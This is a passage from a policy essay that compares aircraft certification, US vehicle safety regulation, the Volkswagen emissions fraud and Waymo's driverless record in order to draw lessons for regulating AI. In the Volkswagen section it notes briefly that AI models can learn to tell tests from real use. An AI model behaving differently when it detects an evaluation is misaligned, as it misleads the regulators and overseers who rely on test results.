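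The agency kept the required factor at 1.5 rather than lowering it to 1.45, and accepted analysis in place of a second test as proof that the modified wing met it. The FAA's later guidance follows the same reasoning. If a specimen fails below ultimate load, the manufacturer has to investigate. Whether it must test again depends on how well it understands the failure and whether the test supports its analysis. An AI developer whose model narrowly failed a required test could also fix the weakness that the test found. But if the developer had no validated way to predict the effects of the fix, a regulator would have much less reason to excuse it from a retest.

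### One in a billion per flight hour

Engineers can compare a wing's strength with its load, but a pump or a flight computer may work normally for years and then suddenly stop. Section 25.1309 therefore limits how likely a failure may be according to how severe its effects are. It requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids designs in which a single failure could cause one, according to the text on CustomsMobile. Hazardous conditions must be "extremely remote" and major ones "remote".

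The numerical limits for these phrases come from an FAA advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which does not have the force of law. The regulation itself does not include these limits, though it does set the factor of 1.5 for structures. The table gives the circular's limits and the corresponding level of software checking under DO-178C, a standard described below.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
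|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Distress or injuries, much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

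British regulators worked out the figure of one in a billion from their standards for Concorde, which date from the 1960s. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused about 10 percent of these accidents. That left a budget of one in 10 million hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard on an aeroplane to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

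(1/1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

All three inputs were rough estimates. If an aeroplane had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, as many as all causes together did in the original estimate. The FAA describes the figures as aids to engineering judgment, not targets for the accident rate, and has kept them because aircraft designed with them have had an acceptable safety record. It accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit because the calculations are imprecise, but a value below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates the failure can happen. The Eurocodes advise similar caution about the probabilities behind their reliability index.

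Designers usually reach such low numbers by adding backups. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both happen in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion. But if one in a hundred failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fluid, the chance of losing both is about one in 10 million, a thousand times higher. Much of a safety assessment consists of looking for such common causes.

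Hidden failures weaken backups too. If mechanics check the backup pump only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed when the main pump stops averages about 0.5 percent. The probability of losing both is then about one in 20 million per hour. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest revision of the rule, requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical and otherwise to minimize how long they stay hidden. One method the agency accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1,000. For this pump, that means a check at least every 100 hours, and the probability of losing both pumps would still have to meet the limit for a failure of that severity.

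A calculated rate can also be wrong because its inputs are wrong. Boeing had estimated that a battery on its 787 would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries did so within two weeks in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board recommended that FAA engineers receive guidance on making manufacturers justify the assumptions, data and methods they use for new technology. The 2024 circular includes such guidance and calls for extra conservatism where a manufacturer can't validate a critical assumption.

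### Software under DO-178C

Failure rates make sense for parts that break at random, because engineers can count the failures of many similar parts. Software does not wear out, but a programming error is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. Three computers running the same program may all fail at once, so identical backups do not protect against such an error.

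Engineers can test a simple device in every possible state. According to the FAA's circular, this may be impossible for a complex system because nobody can list all the states, or impractical because there are too many. The agency instead accepts "development assurance", which means planned, documented work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. This work must be more rigorous when a failure could have worse effects.

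The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, issued in 2011 by the private American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It is not law, but the FAA recognises it as an acceptable way of complying with its regulations. It sets 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C, 26 for level D and none for level E. At level A, someone other than the person who did the work must check compliance with 30 of the 71.

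Many objectives concern traceability. According to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), developers of level A software must be able to trace each system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and tests, and back. Code that serves no requirement counts as a defect for certification, even if it works.

The standard also sets how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. At level C, tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision affects the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deploys a braking device only if the wheels are turning, the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has armed the device. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, but four tests can meet the level A criterion: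 one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time. For ten such conditions, 11 of the 1,024 combinations would be enough.

These levels do not correspond to failure rates, and DO-178C warns against using them that way. "Level A", for example, does not mean that the code will fail less than once in a billion hours. In Coglianese and Lazer's classification, DO-178C is closest to a management rule, though it is far more demanding than California's Senate Bill 53. DO-178C specifies what kind of evidence developers must produce and when someone else must review it.

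### Why testing can't show such low rates

Testing software until it demonstrates the required failure rate would take too long, as two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a ten-hour flight with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, or one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy of the system would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

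Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts, such as having separate teams write several versions of the program and using the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, and Butler and Finelli found that this would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate of a single ultra-reliable program.

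Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking how confident a failure-free test should make us. If someone starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without failure, the chance of another *s* failure-free hours is:

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, while the chance of another billion is about one in a million. A tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. The tester could start with more confidence, based on the design or the quality of the developers' work, but then most of the final confidence would come from that initial belief rather than the test.

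These arguments do not rule out testing for less demanding targets. As a rule of thumb, to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails on average less than once in a given number of hours, testers must run it for about three times that many hours without a failure. A limit of one failure in 10,000 hours requires 30,000 hours of testing, which 100 copies running at once could complete in 12.5 days. A limit of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours.

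The calculation is valid only if the test conditions match those in service and the software stays the same. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI. A developer can cheaply accumulate test hours by running many copies of a model in parallel, but an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that would almost never come up by chance. After the developer retrains the model, the earlier failure-free hours are only indirect evidence about the new version. Current proposals for statistical certificates for AI models face both problems.

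### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a software function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

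The investigations pointed to Boeing's requirements for the software rather than a coding error. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, where it moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. While the false reading continued, MCAS could activate again after a pilot countered the movement, and it did so in both accidents.

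The hazard assessment was also wrong. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off, and these alarms made the situation much more confusing for the real crews. In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and considered the result catastrophic. The "major" rating mattered because it allowed Boeing to depend on one sensor. Under the FAA's long-standing guidance, a single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure.

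Boeing did much of the checking itself. The FAA lacks the staff to review every detail of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, partly because separate groups had received information about it in fragments. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. Airlines' manuals and training then omitted MCAS.

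Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency a say in which of their employees may act on its behalf, and prohibits managers from interfering with those employees. It also restricts the FAA from delegating certification of critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA wrote its 2024 circular partly to carry out the act's instructions on documenting failure modes and pilot response times. Under this guidance, manufacturers have to verify that crews will recognise a failure and can reasonably be expected to respond in time, using simulator or flight tests where necessary. The FAA still considers it infeasible to assign a probability to pilot error.

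The act kept delegation. In 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that some remained, for example through decisions about pay. This is relevant to AI proposals that would let developers' staff, or auditors paid by the developers, judge compliance. Before the crashes, the FAA had more technical expertise and stronger legal powers over Boeing than any government has had over an AI company, but it still missed the most important change.

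### Accidents involving certified software

Certified software contributed to the two MAX accidents and to at least one earlier crash. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. The braking logic kept the devices that slow the aircraft from activating until sensors indicated that both main wheels were firmly on the ground, a delay of about nine seconds. The software worked as its designers intended, but they had not allowed for that landing. The aircraft's speed and a tailwind also contributed.

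In 2008 an Airbus A330 flown by Qantas twice pitched down suddenly over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. A faulty unit was sending the flight computers spikes of false data, and their filtering method could not handle that particular pattern. The aircraft landed safely, but Australian investigators identified a limitation in the design of the certified software.

A narrower claim is easier to defend, which is that in these cases the code broadly did what its requirements specified and the errors were in the requirements or the design. DO-178C is best at finding code that departs from its requirements, so the record gives the standard some support. The evidence that the standard caused the good record is weaker, because aircraft also have backups, trained crews and thorough accident investigations. Similarly, an AI developer could show that a model follows its written specification,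 but the specification could still leave out the situation that causes harm.

### Certifying machine learning

DO-178C does not fit neural networks well. Developers can trace a line of ordinary code to a requirement, but not one of the millions of weights a network learns in training. Zietsman quotes an EASA study that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The rules on testing every decision also lose most of their value. A network performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications on every input, so a few tests can run all of its code but reveal little about its behaviour.

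*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA had issued initial guidance by August 2026. EASA's approach adds phases for data and training to the usual development process. The applicant must define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and give a measurable bound on how well the network's performance carries over to new data. The applicant must also show that the network remains stable throughout those conditions, including unusual combinations. Test results alone are not enough, because no finite set of tests can completely cover a large range of inputs.

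In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It was still a proposal when Zietsman wrote in June 2026. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA recommends starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes systems that stop learning before installation from those that continue to learn in service. The latter are much harder to approve because they keep changing after certification.

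SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324. As of June 2026, they aimed to finish it that December. According to Zietsman, developers would show that they have covered the operating conditions completely, whereas under DO-178C they show that their requirements are complete. They would also trace the history of the data and the model instead of the source code, and give statistical bounds on performance. Once the standard is finished, regulators could accept it as a means of compliance, as the FAA does with DO-178C.

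Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted machine learning into conventional methods up to level C, for example to recognise runway signs. Those methods are not sufficient for levels A and B, where failures could kill people. Mathematical proof is one alternative. A program called Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early neural networks for collision avoidance, but its computing time grows exponentially with the network's size.

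Another option is to put the network inside a conventional safety check. Christensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the German Aerospace Center, tested such a design on simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. ACAS X looks up the correct advice for each situation in a table that engineers calculate in advance. Even one reduced version of the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store most of the table's information in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

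The researchers dealt with this by running the network on every entry in the table and recording each mistake in a second, much smaller table, which they call a safety net. In flight, the system would look in the safety net first, give the stored advice if the situation is there, and otherwise use the network. The combined system matches the original table on every entry. The best networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries. Together with the safety net, they were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

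This guarantee is real but covers only the listed points, and situations that fall between them need a further argument. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the experiment. Most importantly, the method requires already having the correct answer for every input, so that the network only compresses known information, and nobody has those answers for a general-purpose language model.

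Other designs don't use a complete table. A conventional program monitors the network's commands and hands control to a simpler, certified system if those commands would take the aircraft outside set limits, such as a maximum bank angle or a minimum height. The network can then be unpredictable, as long as the monitor and the backup are reliable and the monitor acts early enough. This works because a short program can check bank angle and height. A similar monitor for a chatbot would have to decide whether text gives useful help with a chemical weapon. Developers generally use another trained model for that, and they can't verify that model by conventional means either.

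## Crash tests, self-certification and automated driving

In the United States, a new car model, unlike a new aircraft, can go on sale without a regulator approving its safety. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. The agency buys and tests some of the cars, and can order a recall and seek fines if they fail. Europe and Japan instead require type approval before sale.

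### What the 1966 act requires of a standard

Congress set three conditions for every standard that are still in the U.S. Code: it must be practicable, meet a need for motor vehicle safety and be "stated in objective terms". Practicability covers technical feasibility and cost. Objectivity is especially important under self-certification, because a manufacturer has to know what the result of the agency's test will be before it builds hundreds of thousands of cars.

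The 1966 act applies to every vehicle and part, so a low average failure rate is not enough. An engineering society's standard for turn-signal flashers allowed a certain percentage of them to fail. According to *Wagner Electric Corporation v. Volpe* (1972), NHTSA considered such an allowance inappropriate in a regulation and doubted that it was consistent with the act's ban on selling noncompliant parts. Levy and Perl's proposed limit for AI is also an allowed failure rate, so a legislature that wanted such a limit would need different wording from that of the act.

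### The roof-strength standard

When a car rolls over, its roof can crush the people inside. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Roof Crush Resistance; Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2009) doubled the force that most passenger vehicles' roofs must withstand, from 1.5 to 3 times the vehicle's unloaded weight. In the test, a machine presses a steel plate against one side of the roof above the front seats, then the other. Each time, the roof must resist the full force before the plate has moved 127 millimetres and leave room for an average man's head. A 1,500-kilogram car weighs about 14.7 kilonewtons, so each side of its roof must withstand about 44 kilonewtons.

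A car that lands on its roof hits the ground with more force than its own weight, so this does not give the roof a factor of safety of 3. When researchers dropped six vehicles upside down, the peak forces were 2.1 to 3.1 times the vehicles' weight, which leaves little or no margin.

NHTSA chose the ratio by estimating the benefits and costs of several possible ratios. Manufacturers wanted 2.5. Most of the safety groups that commented wanted 3.5, and several pointed to the strong roof of the Volvo XC90. The table shows the agency's estimates for vehicles with a maximum loaded weight up to 2,722 kilograms. "Equivalent lives" combine prevented deaths and injuries, with each injury counted as a fraction of a death.

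| Required force (multiple of vehicle weight) | Deaths prevented per year | Cost per equivalent life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 80 | $3.8 million to $7.2 million |
| 3.0 | 133 | $5.7 million to $8.5 million |
| 3.5 | 175 | $8.8 million to $12.3 million |

Raising the required ratio from 3 to 3.5 would have cost another $800 million to $1.1 billion a year and saved 42 more lives, or roughly $19 million to $26 million per life, before counting the injuries prevented. For heavier vehicles, up to 4,536 kilograms, the agency required only 1.5, because they account for few of the deaths and need much stronger roofs to reach the same ratio. The agency expected the whole rule to prevent 135 deaths and 1,065 injuries a year, at a cost to consumers of $875 million to $1.4 billion.

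Stronger roofs could prevent far fewer rollover deaths than electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help the driver keep control. More than 10,000 people died in rollovers each year, and roof strength was relevant to only about 667 of those deaths. NHTSA expected stability control to prevent 4,200 to 5,500 rollover deaths a year by stopping cars from rolling over. The agency could make this comparison because it had detailed records of thousands of crashes and had crushed dozens of roofs in tests. No regulator has similar data on how much harm a given level of AI safeguards would prevent.

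The 2009 standard, FMVSS 216a, is still in force. NHTSA removed the older version in July 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Officially Retires Outdated Roof Crush Rule*.

### *Chrysler* and the test dummy

In the early 1970s NHTSA ordered manufacturers to install "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. In practice this meant airbags. To check compliance, testers would crash a car into a barrier at 30 miles an hour and measure the forces on the heads and chests of the dummies inside. Chrysler, Ford and other companies sued.

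In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the manufacturers argued that NHTSA could require only technology that was ready to install. The Sixth Circuit ruled against them on the most ambitious part of the rule, holding that Congress wanted the agency to push companies to develop better technology, as long as it did not demand the impossible or put them out of business.

The rule failed because it did not specify the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The court held that an objective test must give identical results when its conditions are exactly repeated, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. NHTSA had adopted a dummy specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers that did not set the stiffness of the neck and left too much freedom in the construction of the head and chest. Two dummies could both meet the specification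 but record different forces in the same crash. The society's subcommittee had said the document should serve only as a guide, but NHTSA defended it as the best available.

NHTSA promised not to hold a failed test against a manufacturer whose own test had been successful if the difference came from the dummies. The judges called this promise "illusory", because the agency's staff would still have to decide what had caused the difference. They struck down the dummy provision and told the agency to delay the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a proper specification. They also sent back the question of convertibles, because soft-top cars could not pass the rollover test and Congress had not meant to abolish them.

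Judge Miller dissented in part. He thought that "objective" meant only "measurable", that this requirement applied to the safety standard, not the testing equipment, and that the agency could require the industry to help develop the test. He warned that the majority was indefinitely postponing a device that could save many lives.

It would be hard to meet the majority's definition of an objective test with AI red-teaming, because results vary with the testers and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A test with fixed prompts, fixed settings and a published scoring program would come closer. The decision interprets only the 1966 act, so it does not directly limit AI rules under other laws. The judges also left open whether the dummy predicted human injuries well, so a test can meet their definition and still measure the wrong thing.

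### *State Farm* and the cost of dropping a rule

NHTSA reissued the passive-restraint rule in 1977 and estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, which wrap around a person when the door closes. The agency expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99 percent. Owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. Under a new president, NHTSA concluded that the rule might achieve little for its cost of about $1 billion and withdrew it.

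The insurer State Farm challenged the withdrawal. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must give good reasons for dropping a safety standard, just as it must for adopting one. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by not considering a rule that required airbags, since the obvious response if detachable belts did not work was to stop accepting them.

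The justices split five to four over the automatic belts. Belt use was 84 percent in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts and 34 percent in Rabbits with manual belts. NHTSA gave this little weight because buyers had chosen the automatic system and the cars would not start unless the belt was connected. The majority replied that many people forget to buckle up, and that an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found the agency's explanation adequate and thought a new administration could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently.

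Under the ruling, an agency can still withdraw a rule because of serious uncertainty if it explains the evidence and why it is not looking for more. After the decision, the Department of Transportation again required passive restraints, with a phase-in starting in September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief. That date was 17 years after the first proposal.

### From standards to recalls

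In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue that this kind of litigation changed NHTSA's approach. The agency started with ambitious standards meant to make the whole industry improve its cars, but from the mid-1970s it issued few of them and put more effort into recalls. Judges examined the evidence for new standards closely but usually upheld the agency's recall orders. In 1975, for example, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in service could establish a defect, even if NHTSA had not identified the engineering cause.

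Congress contributed to the shift. In 1974, after drivers complained about cars that would not start until they buckled up, it banned NHTSA from requiring such interlocks. The same year, it made manufacturers repair recalled cars for free. Mashaw and Harfst also think recalls fitted American legal culture better, since a recall resembles an ordinary dispute over who sold a faulty product.

They found little evidence that recalls prevented many deaths. Mechanical defects cause a small share of crashes, and many owners never bring their cars in for repair. A good standard makes every new car safer before anyone buys it. Litigation is a plausible cause, as they argue, but there are other possible explanations. NHTSA had already adopted many of the cheapest and most effective measures, and the Reagan administration was hostile to new regulation.

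### Did the standards save lives?

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the early standards had not reduced deaths. He reasoned that drivers take more risks when their cars protect them better, because speed and inattention become less dangerous. He fitted a statistical model to road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers, then projected deaths to 1972 as if there had been no standards. Engineering studies implied that the standards should have cut deaths by about 20 percent, but actual deaths roughly matched his projection. He also found signs that more pedestrians were dying.

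This projection, like Langlois and colleagues' estimate for steamboats, depends heavily on which trends the model includes. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected that Peltzman's figures mixed regulated cars with motorcycles and trucks, to which most of the standards did not apply. Robert Crandall and John Graham used a longer series in 1984 and found that the standards had saved many lives, though some of their results were consistent with a partial offset. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt laws across the American states. They found that belt use reduced total deaths by less than NHTSA had assumed, but found no significant evidence that belted drivers were more careless.

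The largest estimate of the benefits comes from Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA. In a 2015 report he calculated that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. He included equipment that manufacturers had installed before any standard required it, so not all of these lives were saved because of the law. His method also mainly compares the outcomes of crashes with and without a device, and would miss any additional crashes that careless driving caused. But the offset would have to be very large to cancel a benefit of this size, and later studies have not found one that large. Peltzman's claim of a complete offset is therefore probably wrong, though a small offset remains possible.

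### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Exhaust rules in the United States are stricter than crash rules in that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify a model before anyone can sell it. Cars run on rollers in a laboratory through a published cycle of accelerations, steady speeds and stops, which makes results easy to repeat and compare.

Volkswagen wrote engine software that detected this cycle from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide.

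The fraud came to light after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on ordinary roads. The engineers put portable instruments in three diesel cars and found that two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit. California's regulator repeated the tests, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to certify its next models. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

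The case exposes a weakness in the kind of test that *Chrysler* requires. The more precisely a regulator specifies the test conditions, the easier it is to design a product that detects them. AI models can also learn to distinguish tests from real use, even if no engineer intends it. The European Union responded to the scandal by adding road tests with portable instruments from 2017. These tests are harder to cheat, but traffic and weather also make them harder to repeat exactly, so the EU at first allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

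### How many miles would prove an automated car safe?

A crash test measures how well a car protects people after a collision begins. An automated driving system also has to avoid collisions, so an obvious test is to let it drive and count how many it has. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how long this would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or a rate *F* of 0.0000000109 per mile. If an automated fleet had the same rate, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be:

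(1 − *F*)^*n*

To show with 95 percent confidence that the fleet's true rate is lower, testers need enough miles to make this chance no more than 5 percent:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of thumb from aircraft software also applies here, so testers need failure-free driving for about three times the target interval between failures. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

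If someone died during the test, the cars would have to drive further. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence would take about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count of *k* random events is about 1.96 ÷ √*k*, which equals 0.2 when *k* ≈ 96. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can show a lower injury rate far sooner.

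### Waymo's record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Through June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

These miles do not satisfy Kalra and Paddock's test. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, though they did not necessarily cause them. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The company has also changed its software many times, and the national death rate includes rural roads and highways where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

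The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries, an 82 percent reduction, which implies roughly 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it reports 55 fewer, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about three instead of 58. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large, though the size of the benefit depends on how fairly Waymo estimated the human figures.

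Outside researchers have found a similar pattern. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was less data, the rate was 4 percent higher. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, warns that its method of coding written crash descriptions will become unsustainable as fleets grow, and suggests improving national data. Quartz (2026) reports two other limits that analysts have raised: Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare.

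### Recalls and the freeway ban

Despite its good average, Waymo had a series of specific failures. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). The problem came back that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, then three more times on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around police who were slowing traffic.

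California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. By the end of November it had no permanent fix, so its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo had earlier restricted its service in a similar way after a recall over flooded roads.

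Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so a regulator that looked only at crash rates would have missed the risk of a car killing a road worker in a closed lane. California could act quickly because driverless cars need a state permit, which the state can restrict. NHTSA can also order a recall over a defect even if the fleet is safe on average.

Automated driving also changes the economics of recalls that Mashaw and Harfst described. Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them remotely. A second recall in November concerned cars that did not respond properly to police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished updating them about two weeks before it filed the notice. But a quick update may not fix the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry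 into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars over illegal passing of stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

### Rules for automated driving

NHTSA has no standard for how well a computer must drive. Companies certify that an automated car meets the ordinary standards for brakes, lights and crash protection. They also report certain crashes to NHTSA and face recalls if the agency finds a defect. States decide who may operate the cars on their roads. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case.

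Countries that use type approval have tried to specify how well an automated system must drive. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. It originally limited them to 60 kilometres an hour and was later amended to allow 130. The system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided. For some situations, such as another car cutting in, the regulation includes a mathematical model of that driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 19 metres in that time. If the model driver could have stopped in the remaining distance, the automated car must avoid the crash.

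Regulators can write such a model for a car cutting in, but not for every situation on a city street. Regulation 157 therefore also requires an audit of how the manufacturer finds and manages hazards. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft global regulation for a much wider range of automated vehicles and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to run a safety management system, present a safety case, take part in track and road tests, and monitor its vehicles after sale. The draft has one version for countries with type approval and another for countries without it, such as the United States.

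Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broad safety goal and leaves the details to later rules. The government's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Ministers opened a permit scheme for pilot passenger services in 2026 and plan to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

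China relies more on mandatory technical standards. Since January 2026, national standards have covered vehicle cybersecurity, software updates and data recorders for automated driving. The cybersecurity and software-update standards require vehicle tests and a company-wide management system. In September 2025 the industry ministry published a draft standard for driver-assistance systems, with a proposed start date of January 2027. It has been drafting another for fully automated systems. The ministry also approves individual models for narrow operating conditions. The first two models it approved for hands-off driving, in December 2025, could use the function only on certain roads, in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres an hour and in Beijing at up to 80.

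Safety cases and audits are meant to fill the gaps that fixed tests leave. A manufacturer could train its system on a published set of scenarios and still have a car that drives into a closed lane. In a safety case, the company has to explain which situations the car will meet, why the tests represent them and how the company will deal with situations the tests don't cover. An audit can check how the company tests each software update, whereas a test result applies only to the version tested. The disadvantage is that a regulator has to judge the quality of an argument, and the Sixth Circuit wanted to keep that kind of opinion out of car standards.

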